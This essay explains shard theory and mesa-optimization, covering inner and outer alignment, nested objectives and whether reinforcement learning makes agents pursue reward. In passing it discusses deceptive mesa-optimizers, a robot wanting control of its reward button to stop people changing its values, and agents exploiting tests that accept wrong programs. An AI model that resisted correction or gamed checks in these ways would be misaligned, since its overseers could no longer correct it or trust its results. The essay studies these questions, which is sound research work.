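# Shard theory and the regress of nested objectives in learned agents

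## What is the regress of nested objectives, and what would it take to dissolve it?

Shard theory is a proposal about how learning systems, including human brains and artificial neural networks, come to value things. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend), began developing it in 2022. They propose that training produces many separate influences on a system's decisions, which they call shards, and that different situations activate different shards. They contrast this with the usual analysis in the field, in which researchers assign one objective to the training process and another to the trained system, then ask whether the two agree.

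In the usual analysis, if the trained system contains or builds something with an objective of its own, the same question comes up again one level down, with no built-in stopping point. This repetition can be called a "regress of nested objectives", though Pope and Turner don't use that term. They argued against splitting alignment into an outer and an inner part, and reading shard theory as an answer to the regress extends their argument.

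### Reward, policy and the optimizer inside

Programmers train a neural network by choosing a way to score its behaviour, rather than writing that behaviour line by line. They then run a procedure, usually gradient descent, that adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to improve the score. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment, such as a game or a maze, and the score is a number called reward. The learning process uses reward to update the policy, which is the trained system's mapping from what it observes to what it does.

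Most of the vocabulary for what can go wrong comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The base objective is the quantity by which training selects or updates the system. In reinforcement learning, this is generally the reward that the policy can expect to collect over time. The paper's central definition is of an optimizer, a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings, and a route planner is one too. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Most image classifiers are likewise produced by an optimizer without being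 optimizers themselves.

However, training may sometimes produce a network that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", below rather than above) and the objective by which it scores its options the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to find that led to good training scores, rather than one a programmer wrote. They distinguish it from the "behavioral objective", the goal an ideal observer would infer from the system's behavior alone. Even a brick has a behavioral objective in a trivial sense, since it perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like a brick.

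Why would training produce a searcher at all, when it could produce a bundle of rules? For noughts and crosses it probably would not, since a few rules suffice for perfect play. Varied environments are another matter, and the paper has a small model of why. Suppose an environment comes in *N* versions, each of which needs its own policy. Training has *P* bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidates. It spends *f(x)* of them on building a network that can do *x* bits of searching for itself whenever it runs, and spreads the remainder over the *N* versions. Each version then receives

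(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*

bits in all. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, and *x* does not. One more bit of internal search therefore pays for itself whenever it costs training fewer than *N* bits, an easy condition to meet if *N* is very large. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and they note a pressure in the other direction: a penalty on running time favours ready-made rules over search.

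### How two objectives come apart

Training searches for the parameters whose policy has the highest expected value of the base objective, *B*. If the resulting network is an ideal mesa-optimizer, it follows the policy with the highest expected value of its mesa-objective, *M*. Training therefore affects *M* only through behaviour, and any *M* that leads to the same behaviour on the training data does equally well. In the paper's example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent trying to reach a door and one trying to reach something red would earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the trained agent may navigate just as skilfully to the wrong thing.

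Better data is of limited help. Suppose a button always switches on a lamp after ten seconds, and the reward depends on the lamp. In principle, the delay is enough to show that the reward depends on the lamp and not the button press. But training selects on behavior, so it can't distinguish a system that maximizes button presses from one that maximizes lamplight, since both press the button equally often.

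Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the designers want. The usual example is evolution, which selected humans for leaving offspring but produced creatures who care about pleasure, love and curiosity. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches the distinction this way, with contraception and a harmful taste for sugar as examples of the mismatch. Hubinger and colleagues offered the comparison as an evocative analogy that would not survive close scrutiny.

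### The step that repeats

The 2019 paper mostly describes two levels of optimization. It uses "mesa-optimizer" for a whole network that runs a search, and warns against picturing a small agent inside the network. Further levels come up in two cases. A training process that can inspect a network for bad objectives might itself need training by a third optimizer, which would raise the same problem again. And in Eric Drexler's forecast of AI development, AI services develop other services in long chains, so a service in the middle could be a mesa-optimizer relative to the service above it while optimizing the one below.

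Peter Barnett's *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* (2022) is about this repetition. He numbers the gaps: level 0 is between human values and the base objective, level 1 is between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and level 2 is between the mesa-objective and the objective of any optimizer the mesa-optimizer creates. Here is his maze example, with a purpose added at the top and a test building at the end.

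Designers want a robot that leads people out of burning buildings. They train it in simulated mazes and reward it for reaching the exit, which always happens to be at (10, 10), the corner farthest from the start at (0, 0). The trained system searches for routes to (10, 10). To do so quickly, it sets up a route-finder that searches for squares as far as possible from the start. In training, nobody could tell these three objectives apart. If the robot is then sent into a building twice as wide and twice as long, with the exit at (3, 17), the base objective favours (3, 17), the mesa-objective favours (10, 10), and the route-finder's objective favours (20, 20). Even a robot that reached (3, 17) might leave the people inside.

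Barnett doubted that a network would build a second optimizer from its own weights during a single computation. He thought people were more likely to give a model lasting resources, such as the ability to write and run programs, which coding agents now have. He saw the danger in mesa-optimizers that can create another optimizer but can't control it. Weaker ones can't create one, and very strong ones would presumably build only what serves their own objectives. His remedy was to avoid mesa-optimizers. One reader replied that good alignment methods should instead be "hereditary", so that an aligned system passes them on to whatever it builds. In 2023 Barnett added a note calling the essay confused, because his remedy now sounded to him like never building powerful AI. He still thought he had come close to a real problem about delegation.

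Barnett compares the chain to a game of telephone, in which the message loses some of its resemblance to the original at every step. Suppose each objective is a noisy linear copy of the one above, scores on neighbouring levels have a correlation of 0.9, and the noise at each level is independent of the rest. Correlations then multiply along the chain. After three links, from the designers' wishes down to the route-finder, the correlation with those wishes is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, and after ten it would be 0.35.

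These assumptions are only illustrative, and the result depends mostly on independence. Without it, three links of 0.9 are compatible with any correlation between the two ends from 0.22 to 1, because errors can add up or cancel. There is some reason to expect them to cancel, at least in training, because the reward depends on how the whole system behaves. A route-finder that led the robot astray would lower the score, and gradient descent would tend to correct the combination. So a system can end up doing what its designers want even if no single link in the chain is tight. However, a correlation is an average over some set of situations, and an optimizer searches for extremes. The robot's objectives agreed perfectly in the training mazes, but that did not help in the larger building.

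### Two problems under one name

Each level of the regress adds a place where an objective can fail to match the one above. A similar mismatch can occur even when there is only a training process and a trained system. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained model almost surely falls short of its learning objective, however well people specify it. The best network of a given design may be unable to represent the ideal solution, finite data point to a slightly wrong one, and training stops before it reaches even that. The paper notes that some writers call this gap inner misalignment. But the gap is between an objective and a policy, so it would exist even in a system made entirely of fixed rules, with no mesa-objective. Removing inner objectives would therefore not remove every mismatch.

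The explanatory problem is older and comes from the philosophy of mind. If we say a woman chose tea because something in her compared tea with coffee and preferred tea, we still have to explain why that part of her preferred tea. If explaining an agent's choice always requires a smaller agent inside it, the choice is never fully explained. Charles Foster raised this objection to one picture of AI decision-making in a comment that Turner quotes in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022).

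Philosophers have a standard answer to this regress. In *Competition in the brain*, Daniel Dennett (2008) restates his 1978 view that inner agents are harmless if each is less clever than the one it helps to explain. The regress is real but finite, because the simplest agents only add or pick the larger of two numbers, and a machine can replace them. Dennett had originally imagined the parts as a committee with clear reporting lines. By 2008 he thought instead that nerve cells compete for energy and influence, and that he had stopped the regress "at least one step too early", though it still ends at cells no more conscious than yeast.

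In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor thinks the demand for ever stupider parts is too strict. Planets rotate partly because the nuclei of their atoms rotate, and nobody finds that explanation empty. In her view, an explanation can repeat a capacity in the parts if people already have some grasp of the capacity and an objective way to tell when a thing has it, such as the equations of angular momentum for rotation. By that standard, an optimizer inside an optimizer could explain something if there is an independent way to establish that it is there. The 2019 definition is a start because it specifies what to look for, namely a search and a represented objective. But Hubinger and colleagues admit that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists.

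A chess program shows why the explanatory problem and the matching problem need separate treatment. It consists of a loop that lists moves and a formula that scores positions. It contains no smaller player, so the explanatory regress ends after one step. The matching problem remains, because the formula may overvalue queens, and the program will then lose games by choosing the moves that the formula ranks highest.

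### What "dissolving" could mean

The boldest claim would be that a trained network has no objectives of its own, so there is nothing to match to the training objective. Under the 2019 definition, researchers would have to look inside the network and find no search that scores options by a represented objective. Even that might not settle the question. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. A network without search might still push the world steadily in one direction.

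A more modest claim is redundancy, meaning that a system may or may not have an objective, but predicting its behaviour and keeping it safe do not require attributing one to it. Hubinger gave the main reason to doubt this in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. In his example, networks are trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then moved to larger mazes with the arrow somewhere else. One network heads for the exit and another for the arrow. Because they behaved identically in training, he argued, the difference must lie in their internals and in which internals the training process tends to favour. A learned objective is an obvious candidate for that difference, but not the only one. A description in terms of many context-bound influences would establish redundancy if it predicted the networks' paths at least as well as one that attributes objectives to them.

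The remaining possibility is relocation, in which the difficulty only moves. Removing the mesa-objective also removes the question of whether it matches the base objective, but designers still have to know whether all the influences on the system's decisions will together produce acceptable behaviour in situations that training never covered. They gain a good deal if they can check the influences one at a time or tolerate errors in some of them, but little more than a new vocabulary if they need the same knowledge as before. For example, suppose the rescue robot had no inner objective, only two habits from training, moving away from the start and turning towards the far corner. It would satisfy absence completely, but in the larger building it would still walk past the exit at (3, 17).

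## How does shard theory say that values form?

Pope and Turner think that values begin as habits much like the rescue robot's. Reward strengthens the habits, and some later draw on knowledge of the world and on planning. They first developed the idea for people, since humans are the only known example of a general intelligence that learns human values. Their main statement of it is an essay in *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a sequence of twelve posts. The essay's central example is a baby with a pouch of juice, and they offer the details as useful speculation rather than established neuroscience.

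### Three assumptions about the brain

Shard theory assumes that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is wired more or less at random on a small scale. Genes may determine which regions connect to which, but not the fine connections inside a region. If so, genes can't directly make anyone value a particular learned idea. Turner compares this to the difficulty of finding the idea of a tree in a trained neural network. The network has learned the idea, but nobody could have predicted where it would be stored. Genes similarly couldn't specify the location of the idea of juice, because it ends up in a different place in every brain.

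Pope and Turner also assume that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the right answers come from the data itself. Over time it produces a world model, a learned representation of the world and the results that actions would have.

The remaining assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning. Genes do specify some simple reward circuits, such as one that responds to sugar on the tongue. When such a circuit fires, the brain strengthens the computations that led up to it, making them more likely to run again in similar conditions. Determining which computations to strengthen is called credit assignment. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) suggests that a primitive brain region could follow a crude rule of strengthening everything that started running in the last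 30 seconds. This would also strengthen irrelevant twitches, but a twitch doesn't reliably lead to sugar, so over many rewards it would be strengthened much less than a useful movement.

On this account, a learner builds its world model through prediction and its values through reward. Developers train many AI systems with the same two processes, first training a language model to predict text and then applying reinforcement learning. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, Pope counted this resemblance in the theory's favour, but noted that the theory explained a known fact rather than predicting it in advance.

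### From a reflex to a plan

Suppose the baby's genes specify a circuit that produces reward when she is hungry and tastes sugar. She happens to grab a pouch of apple juice and takes a sip. The reward strengthens whatever made her arm move, and after some repetitions she reflexively reaches for a pouch when there is one in the middle of her visual field. She doesn't yet have a world model, so she behaves the same way whether or not there is more juice behind her.

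Later she has a rough model of the room, which includes a pouch she can't currently see. She turns round by chance, sees the pouch, and her old reflex makes her grab it and drink. The reward now strengthens the turn as well as the grab, and it does so while her world model places juice behind her. After enough repetitions, the juice's location in her world model is enough to make her turn round, whereas previously only seeing juice could trigger a learned response.

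Reinforcement also produces planning, after the first habits have formed. The baby's brain has already learned to predict what she will see, which required learning the effects of her own movements. A rule such as "if this movement will bring a pouch into view, make it" needs little more than such a prediction, and reward strengthens the rule when it works. Pope and Turner think that a crude planner develops from many rules of this kind.

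By this time the baby has learned to pursue other things, such as the company of a friendly adult. If she kept turning back and forth between the juice and the adult, she would get neither, so learning should discourage this dithering. Her brain has to settle on one course of action. Pope and Turner describe this as bidding. When the computations concerned with juice are active, they affect the planner in ways that have made juice-drinking plans more likely in the past. They might, for example, bring up a memory of juice at the right moment. The theory doesn't specify a numerical bid or an auctioneer, and it leaves open how bids combine into a decision.

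The baby's juice-shard consists of the reflex to grab, the turn, and the influences on her planner. Each piece that has its own trigger is a subshard. Udell gives a similar example with a lollipop, in which the pieces are added in reverse order, starting with the one closest to the reward. A baby who already reaches for bright red disks cries, and somebody brings the lollipop within reach. Credit assignment then strengthens the crying along with the reaching. In this way, a shard can grow from one reflex into something that operates in many situations, without anyone having given it a goal.

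### Why the shard forms around juice

Pope and Turner argue that reward caused all of this learning without teaching the baby to value reward, because reward can only strengthen computations that ran. The computations that led to the juice used the baby's idea of a juice pouch. None of them had the form "if this will set off my sugar circuit, do it", because the baby does not know she has a sugar circuit.

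When she grows up, she may learn about reward circuits and electrodes that could stimulate them. By then her juice-shard already favours plans that lead to her drinking more juice. If her world model is good, it predicts that she would drink less juice with an electrode in her head, so the shard weighs against having one fitted. In the AXRP interview, Pope called reward the chisel that shapes a system's values, which can look as different from the reward as a statue does from a chisel.

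The same reasoning is meant to explain more complex values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile, which triggers a reward circuit. This strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and the person ends up with a friendship-shard.

Juice is an easy case for the theory, though, because a gene can plausibly specify a sugar detector. It is much harder to see how a gene could specify a detector for having sent an embarrassing text message, and Pope and Turner admit that they don't understand how such embarrassment comes to act as a punishment. Udell mentions another gap, which is that a simple reward circuit has no access to the wisdom that makes older people better at recognising their past mistakes, sometimes long afterwards.

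The argument also depends on the order in which a mind learns things. The baby has a working juice-shard long before she has any idea of reward. A language model has usually been trained on a good deal of text about reinforcement learning before developers begin to reinforce it, so it may already contain a computation that refers to reward, which reinforcement could strengthen. This doesn't show that such a model will value reward, but the example of the baby doesn't rule it out.

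### Active in some contexts, silent in others

A shard affects decisions only when its context activates it. Pope and Turner use "context" to mean the inputs that reach a circuit inside the brain, which need not match the person's surroundings. Thinking about juice can activate a shard even in an empty room. In the AXRP interview, Pope described a shard that activates when a person is thinking rudely and pushes the next thought towards politeness.

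The host, Daniel Filan, brought up people who don't want an Oreo near them, and Pope used shards to explain why they might hide it. A person on a diet hides a biscuit because she knows she will want it if she sees it. If she had one fixed value for biscuits and another for fitness, she would have no reason to do this, because seeing the biscuit would not change how she weighed the two. If different shards are active when she plans her week and when she looks at a biscuit, hiding it makes sense, since it keeps the biscuit shard inactive. Economists have other explanations for such behaviour, for example that people give extra weight to rewards that are very close in time. The behaviour is therefore stronger evidence against a single fixed ranking of outcomes than for shards in particular.

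Filan also raised the harder case of his own veganism. Pope had suggested that choosing food and reflecting on philosophy activate different populations of shards, and that abstract principles seldom have much to do with choosing food. Filan said that a principle does decide what he orders from a menu. Pope replied that this was unusual but possible, perhaps because people learn a preference for consistency in their moral beliefs. That may well be true, but the theory could just as easily have accommodated a philosopher whose principles didn't affect what he ate. Neither outcome tests the theory without an independent way to tell which shards Filan has.

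### Maximizers, subagents and Byrnes's two systems

The standard model of a rational agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a score, and a search for the action with the highest expected score. Pope doubts that this is the right mathematics for values. He points out that researchers can rewrite some neural networks as systems that minimize an "energy function" and still produce the same outputs. Mathematically, such a network is an optimizer with an explicit objective. But the energy function is computed from the network's internal numbers, and a researcher learns no more about what the network pursues by reading it than by reading the weights.

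This is a good argument against inferring goals from the mere existence of a function that a system optimizes. It is weaker against the claim that a trained agent has a fairly simple utility function over states of its world model, which is what people usually mean by a goal. Pope anticipates this reply and answers that such a function, if anyone could extract it from a human brain, would be extremely complicated and nothing like "maximize money".

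Udell sees shards as a limited mind's approximation to a utility function, while Pope thinks a utility function is the wrong kind of description. Udell argues that a complete ranking of possible worlds is far too large for a brain to store, so a brain uses a few shards instead, each of which stands in for one term of the ranking. He expects that shards that bargained perfectly with one another would together behave much like a utility maximizer.

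Pope and Turner say that most shards are simpler than the subagents in models that picture the mind as a society of small rational agents, each with its own goals. Shards generally share one world model and one planner, and have no separate workspace for thinking. Some are sophisticated enough to use the planner and reflect on the future, but Pope and Turner estimate that most are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. The difference is partly one of degree, because some subagent models, such as Kaj Sotala's, include habitual parts that are dormant most of the time and only carry out learned routines.

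The estimate matters for the regress because if an agent's values consist of parts about as clever as thermostats, the explanation ends quickly, as Dennett recommended, and there are few inner objectives to match to anything. But Pope and Turner's estimate is a guess, and others working on the theory have described shards quite differently. Udell thinks that small shards are stupid but that large ones become intelligent enough to negotiate and scheme against each other. He also allows that a shard that doesn't share its feature detectors with the rest might divide up the world in its own way. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, an early attempt to quantify the theory, goes further. When a reader asked its author whether shards were supposed to be reasonably farsighted maximizers of expected utility, the answer was "Basically, yes." If that is right, every large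 shard could have its own mesa-objective.

Steven Byrnes's model of the brain is the one closest to shard theory. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the brain, runs large-scale learning algorithms, for example in the cortex. The steering subsystem contains specific reflexes that evolution built into the hypothalamus and brainstem. Pope and Turner's assumption about random wiring follows his idea that most of the brain learns from scratch. Byrnes gives more attention to what evolution built into the steering subsystem, but the difference is small even there. In his account of disgust, the facial reaction is innate, while the idea of disgust and most of its triggers are learned. Pope thinks the main difference is that Byrnes wants to know how to imitate the brain's mechanisms, while Pope wants general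 principles that would also hold for other learning systems.

Pope also takes from Byrnes the idea that parts of the brain learn to assess a person's thoughts and reward them accordingly. This complicates using shard theory against the regress, because a learned assessor that trains the rest of the brain looks rather like a base objective one level down. Pope responds that the assessor's score shapes behaviour but people don't aim at the score itself, since nobody wants brain surgery that would leave them convinced that everything is going well. This is the juice argument applied to a reward that the brain learned instead of one that it inherited.

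### What exactly is a shard?

Pope and Turner define a shard of value as "the contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher sympathetic to much of the programme, objected that the definition was imprecise and that there was no procedure for identifying shards from a description of an agent. He was not sure how he would find one in a neural network, or even in himself.

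The word "similar" leaves the definition ambiguous. A child who likes both juice and lollipops might have two shards, because the objects are different, or a single sugar-shard, because the same circuit rewarded both. When Filan asked Pope whether any given shard can both suggest plans and judge them, Pope couldn't say. He thought there was no evidence for preferring one way of dividing things up over another.

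If nobody can list an agent's shards in advance, shard theory risks explaining any behaviour afterwards by adding a shard for it. Pope argues that the agent's history of reinforcement limits which shards one can add. Shard theory could not explain a widespread fear of tall sunflowers, for example, because no reward circuit has anything to do with them, and people don't in fact have this fear. This does constrain the theory, but only weakly for people, whose reward circuits and life histories are mostly unknown. The constraint should be much stronger for AI systems, because developers write the reward and can record every step of training.

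*A framework and open questions* shows how much a definition would have to add. Its toy agent has one shard for eating doughnuts and another for staying thin. A doughnut in the room gives the doughnut shard 10 bids and the thinness shard 1, a doughnut next door gives them 5 and 1, and a mirror gives them 1 and 10. The essay leaves open whether to add or multiply the bids when several of these are present, and whether a second doughnut should count in full. Suppose it does, and the agent is in a room with a mirror and has a doughnut next door on each side. If the bids add, the thinness shard wins by 12 to 11. If they multiply, the doughnut shard wins by 25 to 10. So even a complete list of shards, with the bids each makes in every context, would not predict what the agent does without a rule for combining the bids. The essay's author wrote in a comment that a model of this kind would be refuted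 if no consistent rule from contexts to bids predicted the agent's behaviour, or if the only rule that did amounted to a list of everything the agent did.

In *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, Beren Millidge (2023) suggests that shards are loosely connected subnetworks, each producing some behaviour that reward has strengthened. Each becomes more active the more the current situation resembles those in which it earned reward. The subnetworks then compete through something like a softmax, a function that turns a set of scores into shares adding up to one. A merit of this reading is that it is falsifiable. It would be wrong if the network were one big circuit with no separable parts, in which every reward slightly adjusted everything. It would also be wrong if separable parts interpreted the situation but a single process chose the action. Millidge considered the evidence mixed at the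 time, and knew of almost no studies of the relevant kind of network.

The most concrete later proposal is Jacob Drori's *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* (2025). Drori replaces "similar reinforcement events" with similar updates to a network's parameters during reinforcement learning. He would find these by training a sparse autoencoder on the updates. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each item in a dataset by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. Here the entries would be recurring directions of parameter change, and each direction would be a shard.

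Drori did not run the experiment, and size is one obstacle. For a model with a billion parameters, every update is a list of a billion numbers, and a dictionary of 10,000 entries would contain ten trillion. He suggests working with a small subset of the parameters or using compressed dictionaries. There may also be no small set of entries that can rebuild the updates, although he cites a 2025 finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes relatively few of a language model's parameters. The proposal meets Chan's request for a procedure. It is less clear that its output should be called shards, since a recurring change that taught a model to write shorter paragraphs would count just as much as one that taught it to be honest.

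*ai agents have contextual utility functions* (2026) formalizes a different part of the idea by adding a second argument to the utility function. An ordinary utility function *U(s)* scores a state of the world *s*, while *U(s, c)* also depends on *c*, the context in which the agent scores the state. The traditional maximizer is an agent whose scores never change with *c*. The essay argues that such agents are rare among all possible ones. With ten states, three contexts and only two possible scores, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible functions, of which 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ignore context. This count is weak evidence about trained systems, because training doesn't pick functions at random.

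The notation captures the dieter with the biscuit, whose ranking of snacks depends on what she can see. But it describes only her choices, not what produces them. An agent with a hundred separate shards and an agent with a single circuit that takes context as an input could have the same *U(s, c)*, so the function can't be used to identify an agent's shards.

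## Does reward give the trained system an objective?

Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), one of the earliest essays on shard theory, that systems trained by reinforcement learning don't generally come to value reward itself, just as the baby comes to value juice and not the reward that juice sets off. This would mean that a training process doesn't pass its own objective on to the system it trains. If Turner is wrong, a system made of many separate habits might still end up with reward as its single inner objective.

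### What Turner denies

A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner thinks many people read this as a description of the trained agent and expected a clever enough agent to want reward for its own sake and take control of whatever produces it. He calls such an agent a reward optimizer. An agent that gets a lot of reward qualifies only if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent could meet it without containing any representation of reward.

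Turner predicts that reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents that value reward intrinsically and above everything else. He also argues that people misunderstand what kind of thing reward is. A utility function measures how good an outcome is, whereas reward is a number that a learning algorithm uses to change a network.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Later the robot learns what the button does and could press it itself. Like the juice-drinker who could have an electrode fitted, it has no reason to, because it can foresee that pressing the button would lead it to collect less rubbish. Pope remarked that the robot might still want control of the button to stop people from changing its values, but it would then be protecting the values it already had.

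Turner allows for exceptions. If a diner's thoughts before the first bite were about how rewarding the pizza would be, reward would strengthen those thoughts too. A robot that hit its reward button by accident early in training could learn to hit it again, so he would keep the button out of reach until the robot could foresee the consequences. He also expects intelligent agents to have some weaker values about reward, as many people do.

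Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If they did hold for people, he says, anyone who would find cocaine rewarding enough would end up crossing the world to get it.

In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without using a model of what those actions lead to. His examples were REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, and PPO, a later refinement that developers have used to train language models.

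### One update by hand

The simplest policy-gradient rule is

*θ* ← *θ* + *α* · *R* · ∇ log *π*(*a* | *x*)

Here *θ* stands for the policy's parameters, *α* for the learning rate, *R* for the reward, and *π*(*a* | *x*) for the probability that the policy takes action *a* in context *x*. The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. Reward only affects the size of the step and whether it goes along that direction or against it. Doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, which is why Pope describes reward as a multiplier on the learning rate.

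Suppose a policy chooses between two actions by giving each a score, called a logit, and using a softmax to turn the logits into probabilities. In context X both logits are 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The policy takes the first action and earns a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 1. For a softmax, the gradient is 1 minus the probability for the action taken (0.5) and minus the probability for the other action (−0.5). The update multiplies the gradient by the reward and the learning rate, so the logits become 0.5 and −0.5. With a reward of 0, they would have stayed at 0. The probability of the first action rises to 1 / (1 + *e*⁻¹) = 0.73, and then to 0.82 if the same thing happens again.

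If we add a context Y, the probability there stays at 0.50, because a tabular policy stores separate logits for each context. The whole policy consists of four numbers, none of which represents reward. Training has only made the policy more likely to repeat in X the action it took there.

But the textbook description also fits this example. If the other action earns nothing, the expected reward in X equals the probability of the first action, so it has risen from 0.50 to 0.73. On average over the actions the policy might take, the rule moves the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The training process therefore has a base objective, even though the policy has no mesa-objective.

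Chris van Merwijk co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced these terms. In a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, he said the 2019 paper had already relied on this point, because its account of deceptive systems only makes sense if training strengthens computations that already exist. He regarded calling reward an "objective" as a choice of words. Turner thought the choice mattered because he kept meeting researchers who agreed with the point and then reasoned as if agents would pursue reward.

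### When contexts share parameters

A neural network doesn't have a separate entry for every context, so an update in X usually changes its behavior in other contexts too. Suppose a small network represents each context by two numbers, X by (1, 0) and Y by (0.6, 0.8), and computes each action's logit as a weighted sum of them. All the weights start at 0. The same reward in X changes the weights for the first action to (0.5, 0) and those for the other action to (−0.5, 0). In Y the logits are now 0.3 and −0.3, and the probability of the first action has risen from 0.50 to 0.65, although the policy has never acted there. If the network represented Y by (−0.6, 0.8) instead, the probability would have fallen to 0.35.

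The neural tangent kernel is the general version of this overlap. It measures how much a small update on one input changes the network's output on another. Turner uses it in a footnote to explain why he expects learning to build on ideas a network already has. For example, someone who has learned to run from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general.

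For shards, this means that the network's own features determine how far a habit spreads, and a trainer may not know what those features are. One such feature could be that someone will score the result. It would be present in every training task, so rewards for solving mazes and for writing sonnets could both strengthen a habit attached to it, while only the maze rewards would strengthen a habit specific to mazes. Turner himself raised this possibility in 2022 but didn't consider it decisive, because training on many tasks selects just as strongly for agents that do the tasks.

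### Systems that plan for reward

Model-based systems predict the results of their actions, and some explicitly choose the action with the highest predicted reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, searches ahead through possible moves and uses a neural network to estimate how likely each position is to lead to a win. The writer Gwern Branwen argues that reward is plainly AlphaZero's target. The network's estimates derive from reward, and more searching corrects their errors. When they are ahead, Go programs of this kind will give up territory to make victory safer, because the reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

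Turner replied that a system can learn from a signal without pursuing it, and that AlphaZero might be pursuing something that has coincided with reward, such as winning. He would agree with Branwen about a system that worked mostly by searching directly on the reward. Their disagreement about AlphaZero is hard to settle by watching it play, because Turner's definition requires a choice between reward and the task, and AlphaZero gets reward exactly when it wins.

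Branwen gives another example, about model-free training, in which only one of two levers gives a reward. A simple network without any inputs learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it after someone swaps the levers. A network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input pulls the left lever perhaps five more times after the swap, gets no reward, and changes to the right one, without any further change to its parameters. A model-free algorithm has produced a policy that adapts to reward by itself. The 2023 note therefore can't settle what a policy pursues, since a policy from model-free training may do its own learning or planning.

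The note also creates a problem for shard theory's main example, because people plan. Turner had written in the original essay that he thought the main lessons carried over to model-based systems, though the design would affect which values formed. Whether they do depends on how a planner scores possible futures. A planner that scores them by predicted reward is a reward optimizer, but if it scores them by how much juice they contain, the argument about the baby still applies, however good the planner is.

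### Does enough training select for reward?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that when a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour choosing for reward. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, gave the example of an AI trained on human ratings, which can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer the raters will like most.

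Lawrence Chan's version of the argument relies on the variety of training tasks. An agent trained on one task could pursue any of the many things that correlate with reward in that task. As developers train AI systems on more kinds of task, fewer things correlate with reward in all of them, so training should select against agents that pursue imperfect correlates. To use made-up numbers, suppose 1,000 correlates fit the first task, and each new kind of task rules out a tenth of those that remain. About five are left after 50 new kinds of task, but no task can rule out reward itself.

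Turner answers that selecting an agent for something does not always make the agent pursue it, as evolution shows. Turner also argues that selection for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward, such as reaching something red in the mazes where every door was red. Some objectives that fit the data are stranger, such as human approval until next year and something else afterwards, and no amount of past data would rule them out. Predicting which of these an agent will pursue therefore requires knowing how the learning process works. Turner compares people who make the prediction without this knowledge to a gunsmith who concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles because the rifles would give them an enormous advantage.

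That is a good reply to anyone who claims that selection proves the conclusion, but Chan claims only that selection makes it likely. The reply doesn't refute this weaker claim if a network already represents how people will score its work, because reward would then be one of the easier things for it to learn to pursue.

Byrnes replied to both Christiano and Chan that an agent may come to want the task done before it has ever gotten reward in other ways. If it understands itself well enough by then, it can avoid experiences that would change what it wants, as people who have never taken cocaine avoid taking it. Christiano replied that this works only if reward matches task completion perfectly in practice. I think much of the disagreement depends on which opportunities the agent meets in training.

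An agent may never try anything as drastic as seizing the reward button, and it can learn to avoid doing so. But small mismatches between the reward and the intended task, such as a test that accepts a wrong program, come up in ordinary training, and an agent that exploits them earns more reward.

Byrnes added, in reply to Chan, that the programmers are part of the process too. They don't want agents that chase reward, so they will choose the training method and the stopping point to avoid producing them. Chan answered that programmers must judge the results by some measure other than reward, and will then end up selecting for agents that do well on both. Turner thought this overstated what such choices can do. Picking the best of 12 finished training runs supplies at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of selection, far too little to specify a goal. He also pointed out that trained agents routinely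 miss reward that is available. If a glitch in a video game gave a million points for an exact sequence of 300 actions, an agent would almost certainly never perform that sequence, so training could not reinforce it.

### What reward hacking shows

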